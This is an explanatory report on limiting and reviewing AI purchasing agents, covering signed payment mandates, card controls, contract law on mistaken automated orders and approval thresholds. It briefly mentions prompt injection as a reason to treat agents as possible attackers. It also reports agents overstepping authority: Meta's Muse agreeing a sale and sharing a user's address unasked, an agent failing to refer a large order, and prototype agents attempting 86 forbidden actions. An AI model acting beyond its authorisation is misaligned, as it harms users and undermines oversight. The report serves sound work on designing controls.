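The separate program works only if the agent has no other way to order. If the agent has an ordinary email account, it can ask a supplier for 500 heaters, and the supplier may treat the message as an order, which the running total would not include. The company should keep supplier logins and payment details in the separate program and tell its suppliers to accept orders only from there.

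### What a signed mandate contains

So far, only the buyer has enforced the limits. A signed mandate lets the seller and the payment provider check them too. The mandate records what a user has authorised an agent to buy, and within what limits. It is signed cryptographically, so the signature no longer matches if anyone changes a figure.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for such mandates. In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, announced that it had received AP2 and a related design by Mastercard and Google called Verifiable Intent, according to the unofficial Universal Commerce Protocol Blog.

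AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what means. The firm that provides the payment details, such as a digital wallet provider, checks this mandate. Each mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions, and "closed" once the agent has tied it to one purchase.

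A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* authorises an agent to buy one pair of gold trainers in women's size 9 from a single named shop for at most $200. The agent finds them for $199. The open mandates in the sample expire after one hour, in line with the specification's advice to keep the period as short as the task allows. (An hour was also long enough for the ledger agent to spend $50,000, so a short expiry is no substitute for a cap on the amount.)

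Most of the limits in the retailer's table have counterparts in the conditions of AP2's *Payment Mandate*. An amount range works as a limit per order, and a budget as a cumulative limit. A recurrence condition sets how often the agent may use the mandate, such as once a month for at most twelve payments. Another condition lists the permitted payees. No standard condition corresponds to weeks of cover. A company could define one, since AP2 allows new conditions, but the merchant would need the buyer's stock and sales figures to check it, which few buyers would want to share with a seller.

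### Buying while the user is away

AP2 has a mode for purchases that the user doesn't approve one by one. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the order of events:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates from the user's request.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model behind it, shows them to the user. The user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. They include a key that identifies the agent, so that no other agent can use them.
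3. The user leaves. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant sends back a signed statement of what is in the basket and what it costs.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key.
5. The payment provider checks the payment mandate against the user's conditions and issues a one-purpose payment token.
6. The merchant checks the basket against the checkout mandate and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

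If a merchant can't tell whether the purchase meets the conditions, it can refuse to go ahead until the user comes back and approves the basket directly.

All these checks must run in ordinary, predictable code, even if the merchant or payment provider also uses a language model. The AP2 documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page or in a message takes over an agent, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to keep the same separation between the checks and the program that decides, and AP2 extends it to firms outside the buyer's control.

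The protection is weaker for running totals. The checker can confirm that a price is below $200 from the mandate and the basket, but checking a monthly budget also requires a record of earlier purchases. AP2 requires the checker to add each amount to the total after approving it. Unless the checker handles one request at a time, two simultaneous purchases could both pass even if together they exceed the budget, as in the retailer's example.

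AP2 also forbids the agent from signing a second purchase under the same mandate while the first could still go through, but the agent's side is responsible for following this rule. Payment providers may reject overlapping purchases, but the specification doesn't require them to, so buyers should find out whether their provider does.

Farigate, a gate that checks agents' payment requests, records AP2's budget and recurrence conditions but doesn't yet enforce them, because they depend on earlier purchases. Its documentation lists enforcement as future work. A company could sign a mandate with a $10,000 budget and reasonably believe that the agent's total spending was capped, when Farigate had only recorded the budget.

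Confusion over units can also make a limit wrong. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range in cents, and the trainers sample has 20000 for $200. But the documentation's example of that condition has a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A limit of 1,000 allows a hundred times as much spending if a program treats it as dollars rather than cents. Before relying on a limit, a company should try a purchase just above it and make sure that it fails.

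### An unwise purchase can satisfy every condition

A valid mandate proves that the user authorised a purchase of this kind, but not that the purchase is a good idea, as the AP2 documentation acknowledges. If an agent chooses badly, the mandate's conditions limit the possible damage but don't prevent the bad choice.

The shop's order for 540 units at $50 each comes to $27,000, including $12,000 of goods that nobody will want for weeks. If the owner has signed a mandate for up to $30,000 with the usual supplier, the order passes every check. The merchant checks the basket and the payment provider checks the amount, but neither has the shop's sales record, and the merchant would welcome the larger order anyway.

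AP2 can also fix the quantity. Its condition for items in the basket requires an exact number, so a mandate for 300 units would stop an order for 540. But a person then has to decide the quantity before signing, and choosing the quantity is most of what a restocking agent is for. The condition also can't spread one authorisation over several orders. The designers postponed that because they first want a way to prevent duplicate orders. For now, this part of AP2 suits a one-off purchase, such as two concert tickets, better than a shop's weekly orders of varying size.

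Mandates are more useful against other kinds of mistake. The check on payees would stop an agent from paying the wrong firm. A limit of one purchase a week would stop an agent that forgets Monday's napkin order from repeating it on Friday, if somebody enforces the limit. In a dispute, the signed mandates and receipts also show whether the agent exceeded its authority or the user authorised too much.

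### Company cards and orders on credit

Card issuers have long offered companies simpler controls of this kind. A company can usually cap each transaction and the monthly total on an employee's card, restrict the types of merchant where it can be used, and create a virtual card number that works for only one supplier or one purchase. When a merchant requests a payment, the issuer checks the limits and puts a hold on the money. The final charge later replaces the hold, or the hold expires. This is the same sequence of reserving, checking and settling, and it works whether the buyer is a person or a program.

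Cards are better than mandates for cumulative limits because one issuer processes every payment on a card and can keep the total. That total covers only one card, so an agent with three cards has three separate limits. Card issuers also see the merchant and the amount but often not the items, so unlike an AP2 merchant, they couldn't tell 500 heaters from 500 toasters at the same price.

Card controls and payment mandates don't fit the way companies buy most of their stock, which is on credit. They act when money moves, weeks after the order binds the company. The agent that orders $20,000 of heaters every Monday would have committed the company to $200,000 of purchases before a card issuer or payment provider could refuse the first payment.

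AP2 might be adapted to cover such orders. A payment mandate can include a future payment date, so a buyer could close the mandate when it places the order and pay ten weeks later. The order would then count against the budget from the first day. But AP2's published examples all involve payment at checkout, and both the supplier and the payment provider would have to support the arrangement. For now, a company that buys on credit has to keep the running total in its own purchasing system and reserve the money there before each order goes out.

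The company could also give up the credit and pay by card when it orders. The card limit would then apply at about the time the company commits to the purchase. Suppliers often dislike this for large orders because they pay the card fees. At 2.5%, the fee on the shop's $27,000 order would be $675, and the supplier may well add it to the price.

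## Whether the company must honour an order its software placed by mistake

Even with good limits, a company's agent will sometimes send an order the company doesn't want. Once the supplier has accepted the order, the company usually has to honour it, even if nobody reviewed it first. The exceptions depend on what kind of mistake the software made and whether the supplier should have noticed it.

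### Ether at 250 times the market price

The best-known case on mistakes by automated traders is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also made most of the standing offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to the program that placed its offers. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing offers ran out.

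Two traders had borrowed ether from Quoine. With few offers left, Quoine's system calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The market rate was about 0.04. The two traders paid about 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

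Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had not given users enough notice to make the statement part of the contract. Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because of a mistake. Four of the five judges rejected that argument, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

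### What the programmer knew

The majority held that a mistake normally makes a contract void only if it concerns a term, such as the price or quantity, rather than the surrounding circumstances. The judges relied on an English case from 1871 about a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats and got new ones. A buyer who merely assumes that oats are old has to take them, even if the seller notices the error. The buyer does not have to take them if the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats. In Quoine's case, both programs had traded as their designers intended. The traders had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

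The other side must also have known of the mistake, or at least have had reason to know and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority considered what Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed its program, knew. The program always produced the same output from the same input (it was deterministic), so its prices reflected decisions he had made in advance. The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the preset price, and had set out to exploit that. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also have counted. But the evidence showed that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running when data were missing, and that he knew nothing of the fault in Quoine's system.

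Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the mistake did not concern a term, but would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades under the more flexible rules of equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. Boonen's own reaction was to email Quoine at 6:15 the next morning under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason to enforce trades caused by an obvious malfunction when both sides could easily undo them.

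The dissent seems fairer for an error this large. Hardly any programmer will foresee a particular fault and plan to profit from it, so the majority's test will rarely help the mistaken side. But the majority's rule gives traders more certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. A supplier may likewise have bought materials for an order before the buyer notices anything wrong. Mance's dissent allows for this, since a court could refuse to cancel a contract if cancelling it would harm others.

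The case is an imperfect guide to purchasing agents. A language model can place different orders on the same facts, and no programmer chooses the quantity in advance. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said "to have a mind of [their] own". Also, when a buyer's agent makes the mistake, the court has to ask what the supplier knew. It can examine the clerk's knowledge if a clerk accepted the order, and would have to consider a programmer's knowledge only if the supplier's software accepted it automatically.

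### Statutes on contracts made by software

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and the federal E-SIGN Act also applies. Under the version in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The drafters' commentary attributes purchase orders to the company when its computer issues them on receiving certain stock figures.

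The Act protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, if the software gave no chance to correct it. The individual has to report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. A company whose own agent made the error can't use this rule. If buyer and supplier have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a faulty message if the other would have caught the error by following the procedure too. The Act leaves all other errors to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

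UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an order to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result is not enough to change that. But an optional article prevents a supplier from relying on an order if two conditions are met:

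- the buyer could not reasonably have expected the order; and
- the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it.

This article also covers systems that work as designed but produce unpredictable results, so it fits language models better than the Singapore test does. Its second condition is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's. The first condition could be hard for users of AI agents to meet, because a company that knows its agent sometimes buys far too much will struggle to show that it could not have expected a huge order. CILJ, a law journal, describes a 2025 Commonwealth model law that also covers automated contracting and incorporates UNCITRAL's work.

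As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported ruling on whether a company must honour a mistaken order from a language-model agent. The closest recent decisions concern other questions. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that businesses are having to pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. In August 2026, a US appeals court considered Perplexity's shopping assistant, which works through the user's own browser. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court concluded on the evidence so far that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The ruling concerned computer-access law, and Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that it left room for retailers to bring contract claims. Still, the ruling fits the general tendency to treat an agent's actions as its user's.

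### A limit the supplier never heard of

The objection that a company's agent had no authority to place such a large order would be weak even if the agent were a human buyer. Suppose an employee can approve purchases of up to $5,000 but orders $20,000 of heaters. If the company calls this person its purchasing manager and has paid for similar orders before, the supplier can usually enforce the order, because the company made the employee appear to have the authority.

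The argument may be weaker still for software. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) discusses an article by Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the standard US restatement of agency law. DeMott regards agentic AI as a tool of the company that uses it, not as an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the order is the company's own act and the spending limit is a setting on the tool, so a supplier would not have to show that the software appeared to have authority.

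Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* gives authority more weight and predicts that many disputes will depend on whether the user's delegation covered the particular seller, item and price. This is more plausible when the seller can see the delegation, as it can with a signed mandate. A supplier who knows that an agent may spend at most $20,000 has good reason to question an order for $33,000, which would otherwise look like just a large order from a regular customer.

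### The order for 660 units

After one unusually busy week, a shop's trend-following software ordered 660 units at $50 each. Demand then fell back, and the shop needed only 300 of them. The other 360 units cost $18,000.

The shop probably has no legal ground for cancelling. The software ordered the quantity it had calculated, at the correct price, so there was no mistake about a term. The forecast was wrong, but courts generally treat a bad forecast as the buyer's business risk. The US provision on errors doesn't help because the message contained no slip. UNCITRAL's optional article probably doesn't either, since the shop could have worked out in advance what its formula would order after such a week. The shop would probably fail even Mance's test, because although the order is more than six times the usual size, the supplier could easily suppose that the shop was planning a promotion or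 opening a branch.

The shop would have a stronger argument if the software had confused units with cases. If the supplier sells in cases of 12 and the software enters 660 cases instead of 660 units, the order is for 7,920 units, worth $396,000. That is a mistake about quantity, a term of the contract, and a clerk who normally sends this shop 100 units a week should suspect it. But if the supplier's software accepted the order automatically, the Singapore majority's test would be much harder to meet.

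Repeated orders fall in between. Two orders for 2,000 napkins a few days apart could look like ordinary business, even if the café's agent placed the second only because it had no record of the first, but forty identical orders within a minute look like a fault.

Even if the order is binding, the shop may not have to pay the full price. If it refuses the extra 360 units before delivery, a US supplier can normally claim only its loss. If the supplier resells them at $45 each instead of $50, its loss is $1,800 plus the cost of reselling. A supplier with plenty of stock may instead claim the profit it would have made on the sale. If the goods carry the shop's logo and nobody else will buy them, the supplier may be able to recover the full $18,000.

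### Terms to agree before the first order

A supply contract can give the shop protection that the general law doesn't. The simplest term limits what the agent may do, for example by providing that an order above $20,000 binds the shop only if a named person confirms it. The $33,000 order would then have no effect until that person approved it. The shop should put this limit in the signed contract, because a notice on its website could fail just as Quoine's did. It also has to apply the limit consistently. If it keeps paying for larger orders that nobody confirmed, the supplier may argue that the shop has given up the limit. The drawbacks are that the supplier has to check each order and learns how much the agent can spend, which may encourage it to quote just below that figure.

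The contract can also require confirmation of unusual quantities, such as any order above three times the average of the past three months. The supplier would hold the order for 660 until a person at the shop confirmed it through a separate channel. A same-day check would catch a mix-up between units and cases, but it might not catch a bad forecast, because the person would have the same sales figures as the software. Waiting a week would give the person another week of figures, but if the rise in demand were real, the delay could cost the shop about $4,000 in lost profit, and the supplier might lose a production slot. Confirmation also makes the order harder to challenge later, since the supplier can point out that a person approved it.

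A cancellation window helps more with misread demand. With ten days to cancel, the shop would see the next week's sales before deciding. The supplier will probably charge for the risk of preparing goods that nobody buys. If it raised its prices by 1%, the shop would pay about $2,600 more a year on its normal orders. That is worthwhile if the window prevents one $18,000 loss every six years, but probably not if surplus goods keep well and sell within weeks. Free cancellation also encourages buyers to order more than they need, as Hewlett-Packard's resellers did during the printer shortage, though a cancellation fee reduces that temptation.

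Staged delivery lets the shop postpone part of the decision. The supplier could deliver 300 units after four weeks and then 120 a week for three weeks. The shop could cancel each of the later deliveries up to two weeks before it was due. By the first of those deadlines, the shop would have three more weeks of sales figures. The three extra deliveries would cost $450, at $150 each, and the supplier would have to store goods the shop might never take. If demand really had risen, some customers would wait up to three weeks longer. Without the right to cancel, the shop would still owe $33,000 and would only receive the unwanted goods more slowly.

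## Which orders a person should approve

A cancellation window or staged delivery lets a shop get out of part of a bad order, but the supplier charges for it. Having a person stop the order before it goes out is usually cheaper. But a shop can't afford to have people check every order an agent proposes, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones they check.

### What a review is worth

A company should review an order when

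p × d × L > cost of the review.

Here p is the chance that the order is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and L is the money the company could not recover if the order went ahead.

Suppose a review costs $40 in staff time, the reviewer catches 60% of wrong orders, and the company loses half the value of each wrong order that goes out. If 2% of orders are wrong, a review pays for itself on any order above about $6,700. After a sudden jump in demand, far more of the agent's orders may be wrong. If 20% are wrong, the threshold falls to about $670.

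A single fixed threshold is therefore too high after a suspicious week, too low in a quiet one, or both. If the company uses $6,700 all year, the agent can send a $5,000 order after a suspicious week without review, although a $40 review would save $300 on average. If it uses $670 all year, it pays $40 to review a $1,000 order in a quiet week, when the review saves only $6 on average.

The threshold also depends on what happens to unwanted goods.

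| Share of the order's value lost | Threshold when p = 2% | Threshold when p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (goods that keep and sell later) | $33,300 | $3,330 |
| 50% | $6,700 | $670 |
| 100% (fresh food, or goods with the shop's logo) | $3,300 | $330 |

For some contracts, such as the onion deal in Anthropic's office shop, the price is no guide to L at all.

A company can estimate p by counting the past orders it regretted, such as those with more than half the goods still unsold after two months. It can estimate d by adding deliberately wrong orders to the queue, blocking them from reaching suppliers, and counting how many the reviewer stops. Both estimates will be rough, but small errors do little harm. If the company sets the threshold at half the right level, each unnecessary review wastes at most $20.

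The formula applies to each order separately, so a long run of small orders can pass without review. A cumulative limit is needed to stop such a run.

### A trigger for jumps in demand

The company can use weeks of cover as a sign that p has risen and that it should switch to the lower threshold. In the earlier example of a single busy week, the shop normally keeps four weeks of cover. The order after the busy week would raise that to 6.4 weeks of normal demand, or to 7.6 weeks if the software also projects a trend. If a person must review every order that would raise cover above six weeks, the order would be reviewed in either case.

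At $50 a unit, those orders cost $27,000 and $33,000, so a $6,700 threshold would have caught them anyway. At $5 a unit, they would cost $2,700 and $3,300, and only the cover trigger would catch them. That trigger would also catch some orders that were repeated because the first was forgotten. For example, a café that uses 500 napkins a week and orders 2,000 twice in one week would have nearly eight weeks of cover, even though demand had not changed.

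Smaller spikes can still cause excess orders without a review. After a week of 250 units, the rule without a trend orders 430, including 180 that the shop doesn't need if demand falls back. Cover rises only to 5.8 weeks, which is too low to trigger a review. A five-week trigger would catch this order but would also send more harmless ones to the reviewer.

If demand has really tripled, the trigger causes repeated reviews. Six weeks of stock at the old rate lasts only two weeks at the new one, and deliveries take four. The agent can no longer order enough by itself, so a person has to approve every weekly order until the baseline reflects the new demand. That takes about three months if the baseline is a six-month median. Thirteen reviews of one product cost $520, which is tolerable, but a cold winter could raise demand for 500 products at once, and nobody will read 500 requests in a week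 very carefully. When a reviewer accepts that a shift is real, the software should therefore reset the baseline for that product, and perhaps for similar ones.

### Sending part of the order

A reviewer can approve part of an order. After the busy week, the shop can order now the 300 units that replace what customers asked for, and hold the other 240 until it has another week of sales figures.

Suppose each missed sale costs the shop $20 in profit, and each unsold unit costs it $35, because it paid $50 and can clear the leftovers at $15. If s is the chance that the shift lasts, buying the 240 units now pays only when

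20 × s > 35 × (1 − s),

which means s must exceed 35/55, or about 64%. At even odds, buying them now leads to an average loss of $4,200 on unsold stock, while holding them costs at most $2,400 on average in missed sales.

The shop's forecast would fail this test. If the rise in demand will either last in full or disappear, a smoothing weight of 0.3 amounts to a 30% chance that it lasts. The rule orders the extra units anyway because it doesn't include the cost of a surplus or a missed sale.

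If goods keep well and a surplus unit costs only $2 to store until somebody buys it, the required chance falls to about 9%, and the shop should usually buy at once. The shop should also be less willing to hold an order if the supplier charges a lot for a second delivery or may have sold out by next week.

When a reviewer holds back part of an order, the agent can buy some of the held units in its next order. Suppose demand returns to 100 the next week. The forecast is still 142, so the rule proposes a new order for 268 units, of which only 100 replace sales. This would take cover to 5.7 weeks, just below the trigger. If the shop relied on the trigger alone, the agent could buy 168 of the units the reviewer had held back. If a manager also released the original 240 that day, the shop would have eight weeks of cover.

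To prevent this, the new proposal should replace the held quantity instead of adding to it, and the forecast should label the busy week with the cause the reviewer identified.

### What to show the reviewer

For the order of 540 units, a useful approval request might contain the following:

- The software proposes 540 units for $27,000. The normal order is 100.
- Customers asked for 300 units last week, and one hotel accounted for 190 of them.
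- The shop already has 300 units on order and owes 200 of them to waiting customers.
- The supplier allows free cancellation for ten days.
- If sales return to 100 a week, the shop will have 240 units left when the order arrives, worth $12,000. An order for 300 would leave none.

The cause of the rise matters most, because it gives the reviewer information beyond the sales figures. Here the reviewer can call the hotel and ask whether it will keep buying.

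The figure for goods already on order should come from the company's order records, not from the agent's memory. The cancellation terms affect L. If the company has ten days to cancel, the reviewer could approve the order and check it again after a week, as long as somebody is responsible for that check.

The last item is the case against buying. An agent that has misread demand may still justify the order persuasively. Participants in the 69-person experiment did best when they saw the model's reasoning, but they also saw the formula's separate recommendation. The figures against the order should likewise come from ordinary software, or at least from a different model.

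The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. For most stock, it seems sensible to order the normal quantity after a day and drop the rest.

### Hurried approvals and "Allow Always"

There is little direct evidence on how carefully people check agents' purchases before approving them. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, warn that reviews can get worse when requests are too frequent or reviewers are short of time, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it themselves. Still, a buyer who has just approved fifty sensible orders may well approve the next one without reading it.

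If attention does fall this way, a company can catch more mistakes by asking for fewer approvals. Suppose an agent proposes 100 orders a day and two are wrong. A reviewer who checks all 100 might catch only 10% of the mistakes, or one every five days. If the reviewer instead sees only the ten riskiest orders, which include one of the two wrong ones, and catches 60% of the mistakes among them, that makes three every five days. These numbers are invented, but a company could measure its own catch rates by adding test orders to short and long queues.

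With a standing permission, a person approves once and the agent continues without asking. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, handle his sales on Facebook Marketplace. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reports that Muse agreed a price for a keyboard listed at CA$15, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged an evening pickup, all without Robb's knowledge. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, received an automatic "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27, left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating.

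Robb had authorised more than he realised. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from a Czech technology site, explains that Muse let him grant it one-time or permanent permission to message buyers, and he chose "Allow Always". The messages used a template that included the pickup address he had entered. But he had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026). Mint reports that Meta said Muse had not breached its privacy controls and promised a clearer permission prompt.

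A clearer prompt would help, but the permission should also have distinguished sending messages from agreeing to a sale. Meta says Muse needs approval for sensitive actions such as sending email or completing a purchase, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only*. On Marketplace, however, Muse could agree to a sale by sending a message, which Robb had already allowed. A company could make the same mistake by requiring approval for purchase orders while letting its agent email suppliers freely. The approval rule should cover anything the agent sends that commits the company to buy.

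Muse made a separate mistake with another of Robb's items, apparently suggesting he would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged this error. A minimum price enforced by ordinary software probably would have prevented it, but better wording on a permission screen would not have.

The case shows that someone who reviews technology for a living can misunderstand an agent's permissions. It involved one consumer selling cheap goods, so it is not evidence of how often companies make the same mistake. A single $500 order may not be worth a $40 review, but permission to repeat it every week for a year covers $26,000 of purchases, and someone should review that permission as a $26,000 decision. The permission should name the supplier, the item, the highest price and quantity, and an end date, and it should lapse as soon as an order trips the cover trigger.

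### A supermarket system with several triggers

Flowr, a system of six AI agents for supermarket chains, already uses a demand-based trigger. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Flowr*, describe a prototype that they built with a large chain. Its purchasing agent marks a product for human review in any of three cases:

- demand is more than 40% above its four-week average;
- the forecast's confidence score is below 0.70; or
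- no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80.

In the published example, the agent proposed orders for eight products, worth $30,203 in total, and marked two for review. It flagged the order for 420 avocados because a promotion had pushed demand 52% above the average, and the order for 1,100 bags of rice because the usual supplier was unreliable and the alternative cost 10.9% more. The rice was the most expensive of the eight orders, at $7,810, so a $10,000 approval threshold would not have flagged any of them.

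The avocados cost only $399. With p at 20% and half the value at risk, a review would save about $24 on average, less than the $40 it costs. If every surplus avocado spoiled, the review would save about $48. Reviewing this order was therefore barely worthwhile, unless the manager could do it in a minute or two.

Flowr's demand trigger is much more sensitive than a limit of six weeks of cover. In the shop with normal sales of 100 units, any week above 140 would trigger it, whereas the rule without a trend reaches six weeks of cover only after a week of about 267. It would also stop being triggered sooner. If demand jumped to 300 and stayed there, sales in the fourth week would be only 20% above the previous four weeks' average. A manager would have less to approve after a real shift, but the trigger would miss steady growth. Demand that grows by 10% a week triples in twelve weeks but is never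 40% above that average. The trigger also uses only demand data, so it wouldn't catch a duplicate order for napkins.

Supply chain managers gave Flowr's purchase orders an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and usability. Bandara and colleagues did not measure how often the orders were too large or how many mistakes the managers caught. An order can look correct and still be too large. The agent's order table gives the quantity, supplier, price, delivery date and a short justification, but it has no column for goods already on order or for cancellation terms.

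The design is also unclear about when approval happens. The purchasing agent passes its orders to another agent to send to suppliers and shows them to a manager at the same time. Elsewhere, Bandara and colleagues state that the system confirms no supplier order without human approval. If orders go out while the manager is still reading, a supplier could accept one before the manager approves or rejects it.

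### Agents that check their own orders

Flowr's designers later tried letting the agents decide when to ask a person. In *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), each agent reads a set of written rules before it acts, then goes ahead, changes its plan or refers the decision to a manager. One rule requires approval for orders above $10,000, but another requires human confirmation for every purchase order, so the threshold adds nothing as written.

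The team tested four constructed situations ten times each, varying the wording. One involved a $45,000 order with an approved supplier. The agent correctly referred the order to a manager in nine of the ten runs. In the other run, it found the right rules and identified the conflict but reached the wrong conclusion. Across all four situations, the agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs.

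One failure in ten is too many for such a simple rule, and with so few runs the true failure rate could be from below 1% to about 45%. Ordinary software can compare $45,000 with $10,000 correctly every time, and Bandara and colleagues recommend adding such a check where a company needs certainty.

They also report that all 19 referrals to a manager were justified, but that figure leaves out the large order that the agent failed to refer. None of the four situations involved a purchase order that the agent should have sent without approval, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would refer trivial orders to managers.

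Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent that reasons about the purpose of a rule can handle cases the rule's writers didn't foresee. This is plausible for questions such as whether an unusual contract counts as a purchase. But their main example is weak evidence, because the agent refused to contact an unapproved supplier, which a written rule already forbade. They also didn't compare this approach with rules enforced outside the agent.

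A more useful idea in their design is a rule that applies only during a supply disruption, when every change of supplier needs human review, whatever the order is worth. The agents followed it in all ten runs. A company could write a similar rule for jumps in demand. When cover passes six weeks, ordinary software would lower the approval threshold from $6,700 to $670.

Luo and Leon-Garcia describe an invented purchasing scenario in which the agent handles routine reorders alone, but a separate program stops a multi-year exclusive contract and sends it to the purchasing director. The director sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that stopped the deal. That is a sensible place for a review, but no company or real director took part.

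They did test the blocking in a prototype. In 25 supply-chain runs, the researchers deliberately showed every agent tools it had no authority to use. The agents attempted 86 forbidden actions, and the program stopped them all. A script that approved every request stood in for the human approvers, so the prototype provides no evidence about human judgement. It does give an idea of the workload, since the supply-chain runs averaged 9.3 approval requests each. At $40 per request, that would cost about $370 a run.

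### When a review costs more than it saves

The $40 covers only the reviewer's time. If an order written on Friday waits until Monday for approval, the shop's four-week lead time becomes almost four and a half weeks. The shop then needs about 43 more units in its inventory position all year, worth about $2,100. Because the target covers a longer period, the ordering rule also reacts more strongly to a busy week, and the order after the spike grows from 540 units to about 566. Reviewing every order can therefore make over-ordering slightly worse.

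Delay is most expensive when demand has really risen. With 200 extra customers a week and a profit of $20 a sale, a three-day delay costs about $1,700. A same-day review avoids most of this loss, and ordering the normal quantity immediately at least keeps regular supplies coming. For a café's daily bread order, even a same-day review may be too slow.

Reviewers also refuse good orders. Suppose that in a quiet week a reviewer refuses 2% of good orders, and each of these refusals costs 20% of the order's value in lost profit. On a $10,000 order, the review prevents an average loss of $60 but causes an average of $39 in lost profit, in addition to the $40 of staff time. The threshold rises from $6,700 to about $19,200. If the reviewer refuses 4% of good orders, the review loses money on orders of every size. After a jump in demand, when 20% of orders are wrong, the threshold stays at about $700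 even if the reviewer refuses 2% of good orders.

The case for fewer approvals gets stronger as agents improve. If only 0.2% of an agent's orders were wrong, the approval threshold in a quiet week would be almost $67,000, without counting wrong refusals. Some agents may already order better than the people who would check them. In the 69-person experiment, the model slightly outscored people who hadn't seen its reasoning.

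A company shouldn't raise the threshold just because reviewers rarely find errors, since tired reviewers may be missing them. It could take a random sample of the orders that went out without review and check a couple of months later what happened to the goods. If none of 150 sampled orders was wrong, the error rate among unreviewed orders is probably below 2%. The sample should include weeks with unusual demand, because an agent that orders well in ordinary weeks may still overreact to a spike. The company should start a new sample whenever the agent's model changes.
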